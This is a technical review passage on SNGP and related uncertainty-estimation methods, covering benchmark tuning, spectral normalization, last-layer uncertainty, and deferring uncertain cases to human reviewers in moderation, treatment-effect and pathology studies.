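Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, but SNGP's published settings depend on each other. For their 2022 CIFAR-10 results, Liu and colleagues used a ridge of 1 with a kernel amplitude of 20 tuned on held-out data. The benchmark lists the same ridge for SNGP but no amplitude. Without an amplitude, a ridge of 1 limits each logit's variance to about 1.

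A two-class example shows how this affects mutual information. One input is familiar but ambiguous, with equal logits and little variance. The other input is unfamiliar, but its top class has a logit 10 higher than the other class.

| Input | Lead of the top logit | Variance of each logit | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, ambiguous | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar, maximum variance 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.0001 |
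| Unfamiliar, maximum variance 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.48 |

With a maximum variance of 1, nearly every sample gives the unfamiliar input the same confident prediction, so it scores as far less uncertain than the familiar one. Raising the maximum to 100, through a smaller ridge or a larger amplitude, reverses the order. The benchmark's version of SNGP therefore probably scored inputs mainly by how close together their mean logits were, which a plain softmax can also do.

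DDU's results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Its network also had spectral normalization, and its feature-density score was clearly better than the plain network at detecting unfamiliar images, so features from a spectrally normalized network can contain the necessary information. The comparison with SNGP is only suggestive, because DDU trains its features with a softmax and SNGP trains them with the GP layer.

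The ImageNet selective prediction test contains only familiar images, so a low maximum variance cannot explain SNGP's poor result. Part of the gap could come from the ranking of the images, since temperature scaling lowered the plain network's score from 0.927 to 0.914 without changing any predicted class. The rest of SNGP's drop to 0.892 probably comes from a less accurate classifier. Liu and colleagues had come within 0.1 percentage points of the plain network's ImageNet accuracy with SNGP, but Hofman and colleagues started from weights trained for an ordinary output layer and fine-tuned them for only 20 epochs, which may not have been long enough to adapt them to a layer of random cosines.

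SNGP failed most clearly in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects which examples people should label next. One task was to recognize 26 handwritten letters from 16 numerical measurements. The model started with 1,000 labelled examples and selected 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. SNGP's accuracy averaged 29% over the rounds, compared with 93% for a plain network whose examples were selected at random.

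SNGP must have failed to learn the task itself, because bad choices of examples can't explain this result. By the end, the model had 11,000 of the 16,000 available training examples, and almost any selection of that size would have been good enough for an ordinary classifier. DUQ and two other methods did even worse on these letters, at 16% to 20%, so the shared training recipe probably suited several methods badly.

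For SNGP, one possible cause is the length-scale. The network had 1,024 hidden units. If the features of two similar letters differ by 0.2 in each dimension, they are 6.4 apart, and an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 1 gives them a correlation of about one in a billion. The layer can then memorize its training examples but can barely generalize from one to another. A longer length-scale would fix this, as would layer normalization with a suitable scale.

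I think tuning explains most of SNGP's poor results in this benchmark, although nobody can be sure without rerunning it. Tuning only partly excuses these results, because a plain network, temperature scaling and an ensemble all worked with standard settings, and people who install a package often use its defaults.

### Comparing estimates with the true uncertainty

Benchmarks like these judge uncertainty indirectly, through tasks it is supposed to help with. Wizgall and colleagues built regression problems in which they could compute the correct uncertainty. They took the inputs of 13 real tables of data, such as measurements of wine or concrete, and replaced the real targets with invented ones:

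1. Draw a function at random from a known prior (a GP, a sum of decision trees or a small Bayesian neural network).
2. Evaluate it at the training inputs and add noise of known size.
3. Use the same prior to compute which functions remain plausible given those noisy values.
4. Train each method on the noisy values and compare its uncertainty with the answer from step 3.

Their target for epistemic uncertainty at an input $x$ is

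$$\text{Var}\left[f(x)\mid\text{data}\right] + \left(\hat y(x)-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid\text{data}\right]\right)^2,$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the method's own prediction. If the plausible functions have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 at $x$, and the method predicts 5, the target is 1 + 4 = 5. The second term counts errors that come from a poor model or poor training, which a method's own variance usually leaves out. All 17 methods in the main comparison did track the first term better than the total.

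The SNGP in this study is a regression version with an extra output for the noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Its precision matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = rI + \sum_i \frac{\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top}{\sigma^2(x_i)}.$$

The regression version weights each example in proportion to how precisely it was measured, so it avoids the tiny weights that SNGP gives to examples it classifies confidently.

Across 3,120 problems, SNGP and a sparse GP with inducing points agreed best with the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. SNGP's rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.65, compared with a range of 0.16 to 0.69 across all methods. Deep kernel learning, which puts an exact GP on unconstrained features, reached only 0.38. An exact GP on the raw inputs, the sparse GP and SNGP were the three best methods for epistemic uncertainty, regardless of which prior had generated the functions.

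SNGP also kept its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty reasonably separate. The correlation between them was 0.46, compared with an average of 0.42 between the true posterior variance and the true noise. Wizgall and colleagues point out that the true quantities are correlated because noisy data leave more functions plausible. Earlier evaluations, including a 2024 benchmark by Bálint Mucsányi, Michael Kirchhof and Seong Joon Oh, had treated a high correlation between a method's two estimates as a fault.

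Tuning may explain why these results differ so much from the *probly* results. Wizgall and colleagues ran 30 trials to tune each method for each of 312 combinations of dataset, prior, noise pattern and data coverage. For SNGP, they tuned the ridge between 0.001 and 10, as well as the length-scale, the norm bound and the number of random features. They selected settings by likelihood on held-out training data, without using the true uncertainty, so a practitioner could do the same.

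The problems were also easier for a distance-based method, because each input had only 4 to 21 numbers and ordinary distance between inputs was meaningful. The two GPs without a neural network did about as well as SNGP, so there is little reason to use a network on such data. The study shows that SNGP can recover the right uncertainty when distance between inputs is a good guide to it, which isn't true of pixel distance between images.

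### When spectral normalization helps

Liu and colleagues had found that spectral normalization added almost nothing on CIFAR-10 once they had tuned the GP layer, but Wizgall and colleagues found a clear benefit on their tabular problems. They retrained eight other neural network methods with spectral normalization, tuning the bound between 0.5 and 3. They also tried strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to test whether any regularization would give the same benefit.

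The table shows the change in each method's rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty, and its prediction error as a fraction of the original network's.

| Method | Change with spectral normalization | Change with weight decay | Error with spectral normalization | Error with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Last-layer Laplace with a function-space prior | +0.11 | +0.05 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
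| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Last-layer Laplace is the method most similar to SNGP. It fits a Gaussian over the output weights of a trained network, but uses the network's features directly instead of passing them through random cosines. With spectral normalization, its results came close to SNGP's.

Some of the benefit could come from a better fit, since prediction error also fell sharply. To check, Wizgall and colleagues measured how well each network kept the relative distances between nearby inputs. Spectral normalization improved this for all eight methods, and weight decay barely changed it. Among the Laplace networks with spectral normalization, those that improved most at keeping distances also improved most at tracking the true posterior variance, even after allowing for changes in accuracy. This is a correlation,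 but it is the most direct evidence so far that spectral normalization works by preserving distances, as Liu and colleagues proposed.

The benefit probably appeared here and not on CIFAR-10 because these networks had no batch normalization or convolutions, so the cap applied to the true spectral norm, and because the tuned bounds were at most 3, compared with 6 for images. The distance theorem still does not apply, because each block applies a ReLU after adding its correction, which can make the features of two different inputs identical by setting them to zero.

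Deeper networks preserved distances less well and tended to gain more from spectral normalization. The networks had at most four residual blocks, and Wizgall and colleagues suggest that spectral normalization might matter even more in larger networks.

### Does a last layer miss part of the uncertainty?

A GP output layer computes its variance as if the features were certain. But a different random initialization could have produced different features that fit the training data equally well, and the variance does not include this uncertainty. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* quotes Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, who objected in 2026 that last-layer methods miss "uncertainty induced by earlier layers".

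If the training data contain only bananas, which are yellow and long, and limes, which are green and round, one network may learn to use colour and another shape. A lemon is yellow and round, so the first network classifies it as a banana and the second as a lime, and an ensemble of the two is uncertain. A GP layer on the first network's features has low variance for the lemon, because those features encode only colour and the lemon's colour matches a banana's.

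The reply is that SNGP relies on distance from the training data rather than disagreement. It is designed to keep both colour and shape in the features, so that the lemon is far from everything in the training data. Suppose the features are (colour, shape), with bananas at (1, 1), limes at (0, 0) and the lemon at (1, 0). With one training example each of a banana and a lime, an RBF kernel and a noise variance of 0.1, the GP's variance is 0.50 at the lemon and 0.09 at the banana. If the features keep only colour, the variance at the lemon also falls to 0.09. The reply therefore depends on how well the hidden layers preserve distance.

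*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* takes on the objection more directly. It compares uncertainty about the last layer's weights with uncertainty about all the weights, using a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + J(x)(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights that can vary. A Gaussian prior on those weights makes this a GP with the kernel $J(x)J(x')^\top$. If only the last layer can vary, $J(x)$ is the feature vector and the kernel is $h(x)^\top h(x')$. Letting all the weights vary adds a similar term for every earlier layer.

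The paper's theory compares the marginal likelihoods of the two GPs for networks with random weights, as the width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. Including every layer has an advantage only when there are far more examples than units per layer. The experiments suggest that even this advantage disappears after training. On regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version gave equally good uncertainty estimates with much less computation and memory, and it often rivalled deep ensembles.

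This is good evidence that adding the earlier layers to a linear approximation is not worth the extra computation. It doesn't fully resolve the objection, because both versions start from a single trained network and describe only small changes to it. Neither would include a network that had learned shape instead of colour, because its weights would be too different. The kernel is also linear in the features, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to SNGP's RBF kernel.

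Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. Red wines as a group are chemically far from white wines, so distance from the training data alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.98. They then selected red and white wines at matching distances, so that distance gave almost no help. The selected red wines were unusual mainly in their combination of properties, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity.

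| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, distances matched |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data (Mahalanobis) | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Exact GP | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

SNGP was as good as any method on the full set but close to chance on the matched one, where the ensemble did best. The classifier's AUROC of 0.954 was much higher than the ensemble's 0.666, but the classifier had been trained on red wines. When the targets came from a GP prior, even the true posterior variance had an AUROC of only 0.643, about the same as the ensemble's 0.645.

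In those GP problems, the true variance was 36% higher for the matched red wines than for the matched white ones. The ensemble's estimate was 49% higher and SNGP's was 15% lower. The objection is therefore right in this case, because disagreement between networks picked up real uncertainty that SNGP's variance missed. The test used one pair of datasets and only about 134 wines of each colour after matching, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

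Although the ensemble was better at detecting the unusual red wines, SNGP was better at ranking the uncertainty of ordinary white wines. With distance from the training data held constant, SNGP's estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true posterior variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble.

An ensemble of SNGPs can include both kinds of information. If member $m$ gives a logit with mean $g_m$ and variance $v_m$, the variance of the combined prediction is

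$$\text{average of } v_m \;+\; \text{variance of } g_m.$$

The first term reflects distance from the training data and the second reflects disagreement. If three members all give a logit of 4 with a variance of 10, the total variance is 10, all from distance. If they give logits of 6, 0 and −6 with a variance of 0.1 each, the total is 24.1, nearly all from disagreement. Liu and colleagues had already found that ensembles of SNGPs detect unfamiliar inputs better than single SNGPs. Wizgall and colleagues did not include such an ensemble, and the matched wines would be a good test for it.

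## 2021 to 2026: using the variance to hand decisions to people

The main practical use of an uncertainty estimate is to decide which cases a model should handle and which should go to a person. A chatbot can pass an out-of-scope request to a member of staff, and a diagnostic model can leave an odd-looking slide to a pathologist. The rule is always to defer a case if its uncertainty score is above a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* traces the idea to Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases, which long predates deep learning.

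### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose an error costs $C_e$, a review costs $C_r$, and the model's answer is right with probability $p$. Letting the model decide has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$. If the reviewer is wrong with probability $e$, a review has an expected cost of $C_r + eC_e$. Review is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p > \frac{C_r}{C_e} + e.$$

If an error costs 200 euros, a review costs 10 euros and the reviewer is never wrong, the threshold is 0.05. If the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.07 because each review is worth less.

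Suppose a two-class SNGP produces a mean logit of 4 for each of two inputs. The plain logistic function gives each a 1.8% chance of error, so the model would keep both. If the first input is familiar and its logit has a variance of 0.1, the mean-field adjustment barely changes that chance, and keeping the case would cost about 4 euros on average. If the second is unfamiliar and its logit has a variance of 10, the adjustment raises its chance of error to 14%. Keeping it would cost 28 euros on average, so it should go to a person.

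One kind of error is often much worse than the other. Let $p$ now be the probability of cancer, and suppose the loss is 1,000 for a missed cancer, 100 for a false alarm and 10 for a review. The expected loss is $1000p$ for answering "no cancer" and $100(1-p)$ for answering "cancer". If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected loss for every $p$ between 0.01 and 0.90.

### Setting the threshold from capacity

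Many organizations have a fixed number of reviewers, so they can't choose how many cases to review. If they can check 10% of cases, they set the threshold at the score that 10% of cases exceed. With the number of reviews fixed, only the ranking of the cases matters if all errors are equally serious.

A team needs calibrated probabilities if it uses a cost threshold to choose which cases to review, but not if it has a fixed number of reviews. Suppose four cases have true error probabilities of 0.30, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01, and an overconfident model halves all of them. A team with time for two reviews still checks the right two. A team using the cost threshold of 0.05 should check the same two, but the model's estimate for the second is 0.04, so that case goes unchecked at an expected cost of 16 euros instead of 10 euros for a review.

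The two kinds of threshold also behave differently when the data change. If a new scanner makes most images look unfamiliar, a fixed cut-off sends reviewers many more cases, while a fixed quota keeps their workload steady but leaves the remaining unfamiliar images unreviewed.

### Toxic comments

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied the fixed-budget case. They trained BERT models to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then tested them on more Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

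They measured the accuracy of the model and moderator together. If the model sends a fraction $\alpha$ of comments to a moderator who is always right, then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency},$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. A model with 92% accuracy that sends 10% of comments for review, 40% of them wrongly classified, reaches 96%. They preferred a version based on AUROC, because accuracy says little when toxic comments are rare. On the news sites, a program that called every comment harmless would be 97.5% accurate, which is better than any of their models trained with the ordinary loss.

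The table covers the models trained with focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples. "Finding errors" is the area under the precision-recall curve when the uncertainty score is used to detect the model's mistakes. Each ensemble has ten members.

| Model | Wikipedia: ECE | Wikipedia: finding errors | News: ECE | News: finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.149 | 0.380 | 0.197 | 0.302 |
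| SNGP | 0.008 | 0.389 | 0.018 | 0.318 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.144 | 0.389 | 0.190 | 0.319 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.154 | 0.384 | 0.200 | 0.304 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.008 | 0.385 | 0.018 | 0.321 |

SNGP was far better calibrated than the plain network but only slightly better at ranking its errors. This is a small gain for moderators with a fixed budget, but it would be a large one for someone using a cost threshold. However, fitting a temperature to held-out data might have fixed much of the plain network's calibration, since its probabilities were generally too close to 0.5. The variance adjustment only moves probabilities closer to 0.5, so SNGP's better calibration probably came from the GP layer learning larger logits. With the ordinary loss, SNGP had no calibration advantage on Wikipedia (0.028 compared with 0.025 for the plain network).

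An ensemble of SNGPs was the best combined system on Wikipedia. On the news comments, the ordinary deep ensemble had the best AUROC and the ensemble of SNGPs had the best AUPRC. Dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency, but it never had the best combined AUROC or AUPRC because its underlying classifications were weaker.

Moderation systems commonly send reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity probability $p$. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending those with the highest uncertainty score $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. On Wikipedia, switching to the uncertainty score improved the combined AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review budget they tested. They reported that review efficiency rose by more than 30 percentage points. A comment with a toxicity probability of 0.99 is usually toxic, so reviewing it rarely changes the decision.

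On some measures, choosing comments for review by uncertainty worked better only when moderators reviewed a small share of them. It caught more errors until they were reviewing about 15% of the Wikipedia comments or 2% of the news comments, after which choosing by toxicity score caught more. The models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a long enough list of comments rated toxic contained most of the mistakes.

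No moderators took part in the study. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deciding when AI agents are reliable enough to deploy, explicitly assumes a success rate for the reviewer, which it sets at 90% for its clinical test cases. If the reviewer is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, the gain in combined accuracy is $\alpha$ times the difference between the review efficiency and $e$. With $e$ at 0.1, the 92% model above would reach 95% instead of 96%, and reviewing a batch in which the model is wrong less than 10% of the time would lower accuracy. $e$ is probably higher on deferred comments than on average ones, since people often disagree about comments that are hard for a model to classify.

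### Treatment effects

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested deferral on a regression problem with DUE, their inducing-point model. The task is to predict how much a treatment would change each person's outcome, using data on about 750 people from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). Nobody can observe this effect in real data, because the same person can't be both treated and untreated, but the benchmark's outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known.

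The GP takes a person's features plus a 0 for no treatment or a 1 for treatment. Asking it about both versions of the same person at once gives a joint Gaussian distribution over the two outcomes, $y_0$ and $y_1$. The predicted effect is the mean of $y_1 - y_0$, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}[y_1-y_0] = \text{Var}[y_0] + \text{Var}[y_1] - 2\,\text{Cov}[y_0,y_1].$$

The variance of the effect depends heavily on the covariance between the two outcomes. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and the covariance is 0, the effect has a variance of 2. If the covariance is 0.9, the effect's variance is only 0.2, because most of the uncertainty is about the person's general health and cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other.

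The formula also gives a high variance for people for whom the data cover only one of the two options. If the training data include many similar people who received the treatment but none who did not, $y_1$ might have a variance of 0.1 and $y_0$ a variance of 1. With a covariance of 0.05, the effect has a variance of 1.0. The model can predict the person's outcome with treatment, but not whether treatment is better than no treatment.

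Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 100 inducing points and a spectral norm bound of 0.95. The distance theorem requires a bound below 1, and this one is much tighter than those used for images. The table gives the root mean squared error on the people who were not deferred, averaged over 1,000 trials. TARNet is a standard neural network for treatment effects, and BART is a method based on decision trees. In the shifted version of the data, the test population differs from the training population.

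| Method | Shifted data, 50% deferred: at random | Shifted data, 50% deferred: by uncertainty | Original data, 10% deferred: at random | Original data, 10% deferred: by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| TARNet with dropout | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column. On the original data, deferring the 10% of people with the most uncertain predictions nearly halved its error, which implies that they accounted for roughly three quarters of the squared error. This is much better than deferring people at random, which leaves the average squared error about the same.

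On the shifted data, DUE's advantage comes more from its predictions than from its uncertainty estimates. DUE already had the lowest error under random deferral, and deferring by uncertainty instead cut that error by 36%, compared with 45% for TARNet with dropout. The experiment did not include SNGP, so it doesn't show whether inducing points work better than random features for deferral.

### Thresholds on the variance alone

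Some recent systems apply the threshold directly to SNGP's variance. *Multi-layered maps of neuropil with segmentation-guided contrastive learning* (2023) does this when mapping brain tissue, where the training labels cover only some of the cell types. The classifier rejects unfamiliar cells instead of assigning them to a known type.

Xue, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, set two variance thresholds for a model that predicts diabetes from health survey data. The lower one, 0.010, maximizes Youden's index, which here is the share of wrong predictions that fall above the threshold minus the share of correct predictions that do. The upper one, 0.034, was the highest variance in the validation data. In their scheme, users can trust predictions below the lower threshold, should weigh the consequences of an error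 for those in the middle range, and should treat those above the upper threshold as outside the model's scope.

Both choices are convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Youden's index gives the two error rates equal weight, so it ignores any difference in how harmful the two errors are. The upper threshold depends on the single most unusual person in the validation set and can only rise as that set grows.

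The model was trained on data from white non-Hispanic people, and the shifted test data came from everyone else. The average variance was 0.0085 for the original population and 0.041 for the shifted one, so a typical person in the shifted group was above the upper threshold. Yet the model was 83% accurate on that group, compared with 87% on the original one. A clinic using this rule would have a person decide for most patients from minority groups and would use the model mainly for the population it was trained on. But Xue and colleagues added random noise to the shifted data to exaggerate the difference, so the effect on real patients would probably be smaller.

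### Ambiguous cases close to the training data

A threshold on distance alone misses inputs that are familiar but hard. Suppose the training set contains 100 scrawls nearly identical to the one halfway between a 1 and a 7, half of them labelled 1 and half labelled 7. The model correctly predicts 0.5 for that scrawl, and either answer will be wrong half the time. But the variance is very low because the training set has so many similar examples.

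In SNGP, the scrawl's variance is even lower than a clear digit's, because training examples reduce the variance less when the model predicts them confidently. With a ridge of 1, the scrawl has a variance of 0.04, while a clear 7 with 100 similar training examples and predictions of 0.99 has a variance of 0.50. Deferring by variance would send the clear 7 to a person before the scrawl.

This isn't a defect in the variance as a measure of missing data. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025), a study of clinical decision support, reports that SNGP's variance closely follows how sparse the data are and stays separate from label noise, whereas ensembles mix the two. A deferral rule has to account for both sparse data and label noise.

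Uncertainty based on the decision boundary, by contrast, can miss unfamiliar inputs. In TensorFlow's toy problem with two crescents, a plain network would never send the unfamiliar third cluster to a person. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that pick out names in text. Their confidence had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.46 with how well they tagged a document, but almost no correlation with the share of names that were new to them.

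SNGP's adjusted probability combines the two signals. With a threshold of 0.05, a two-class model keeps a case only if the size of its logit exceeds $2.94\sqrt{1+0.39v}$, where $v$ is the variance. This cutoff is 2.9 when the variance is 0 and 6.5 when it is 10. The model therefore sends a person both the scrawl, which has a logit near 0, and an unfamiliar input with a logit of 4 and a variance of 10.

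But an unfamiliar input with a logit of 10 and the same variance still gets through. If it belongs to none of the classes, every available answer is wrong, however large its logit. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an input is in-domain, as in the 2020 argument for distance awareness. The chance of an error is then

$$(1-\pi) + \pi(1-p).$$

With $\pi = 0.96$ and $p = 0.98$, this is 0.059, which is above the threshold of 0.05, although $p$ alone would give an error rate of only 0.02. Since $\pi$ is hard to estimate, a practical system can check separately for unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous ones.

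Deferring an ambiguous case also helps only if the person knows something the model doesn't, such as the rest of the postcode.

### Lung cancer slides

The best-documented recent system, TRUECAM, uses both checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built it to distinguish two subtypes of lung cancer on microscope slides (*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, 2026). An SNGP first screens out slides that don't belong, and a second step abstains when the subtype is too uncertain. TRUECAM also discards the parts of each slide that don't help distinguish the subtypes.

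The second step is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from a permitted error rate instead of a cost or a budget. For a 5% error rate, the method takes 100 patients with known diagnoses, computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct subtype, and finds the 96th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.70, the system reports every subtype with a probability of at least 0.30. It reports one subtype for a patient with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, but both for a patient with 0.60 and 0.40, which counts as an abstention. If new patients resemble the 100, the reported set will include the true subtype about 95% of the time.

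On a test set of 89 patients, an ordinary network misclassified 14. TRUECAM abstained on about 15 and misclassified fewer than 4. Part of this improvement came before any abstention, because the SNGP with the uninformative parts of the slides removed was already about 90% accurate (roughly nine errors). Abstaining then removed about five errors, so about a third of the abstentions were on patients the system would have misclassified, compared with a tenth if it had picked patients at random.

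Stricter error targets require pathologists to review far more cases. At a 1% error rate, with no parts of the slides discarded, the published comparison implies that the system gave a single correct answer for about 37 of the 89 patients. On slides from a different collection, the figure was about 66 of 316. Pathologists would have had to examine most of the remaining cases.

TRUECAM needs the SNGP because conformal prediction's guarantee fails if the new slides are unlike the old ones. Zhang and colleagues mixed the cancer slides with an equal number of normal tissue slides, for which neither subtype is correct. Screening that caught 98% of the normal slides raised how often the reported set was right from 48% to 93%.

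This screening also rejected 13% of the valid slides. If 50 of 1,000 incoming slides were normal tissue, pathologists would receive 49 of them along with about 124 cancer slides that the model could have handled.

The best screening score depended on the network. For a network trained from scratch on these slides, a score based on class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.960 and one based on variance had 0.910. With features from CONCH, a large model pre-trained on pathology images, the class-probability score had 0.854 and the variance score had 0.993. A hospital can't know in advance which score will work best on its unfamiliar slides, and it may not have examples to test the scores on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold chosen in testing may not work as well in use, so they added a correction that makes the system abstain more often as more unfamiliar slides get past the screening.

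All these results come from stored slides, and no pathologist received the deferred cases. Zhang and colleagues say prospective studies still need to examine how pathologists would use or override the system and whether patients would benefit.
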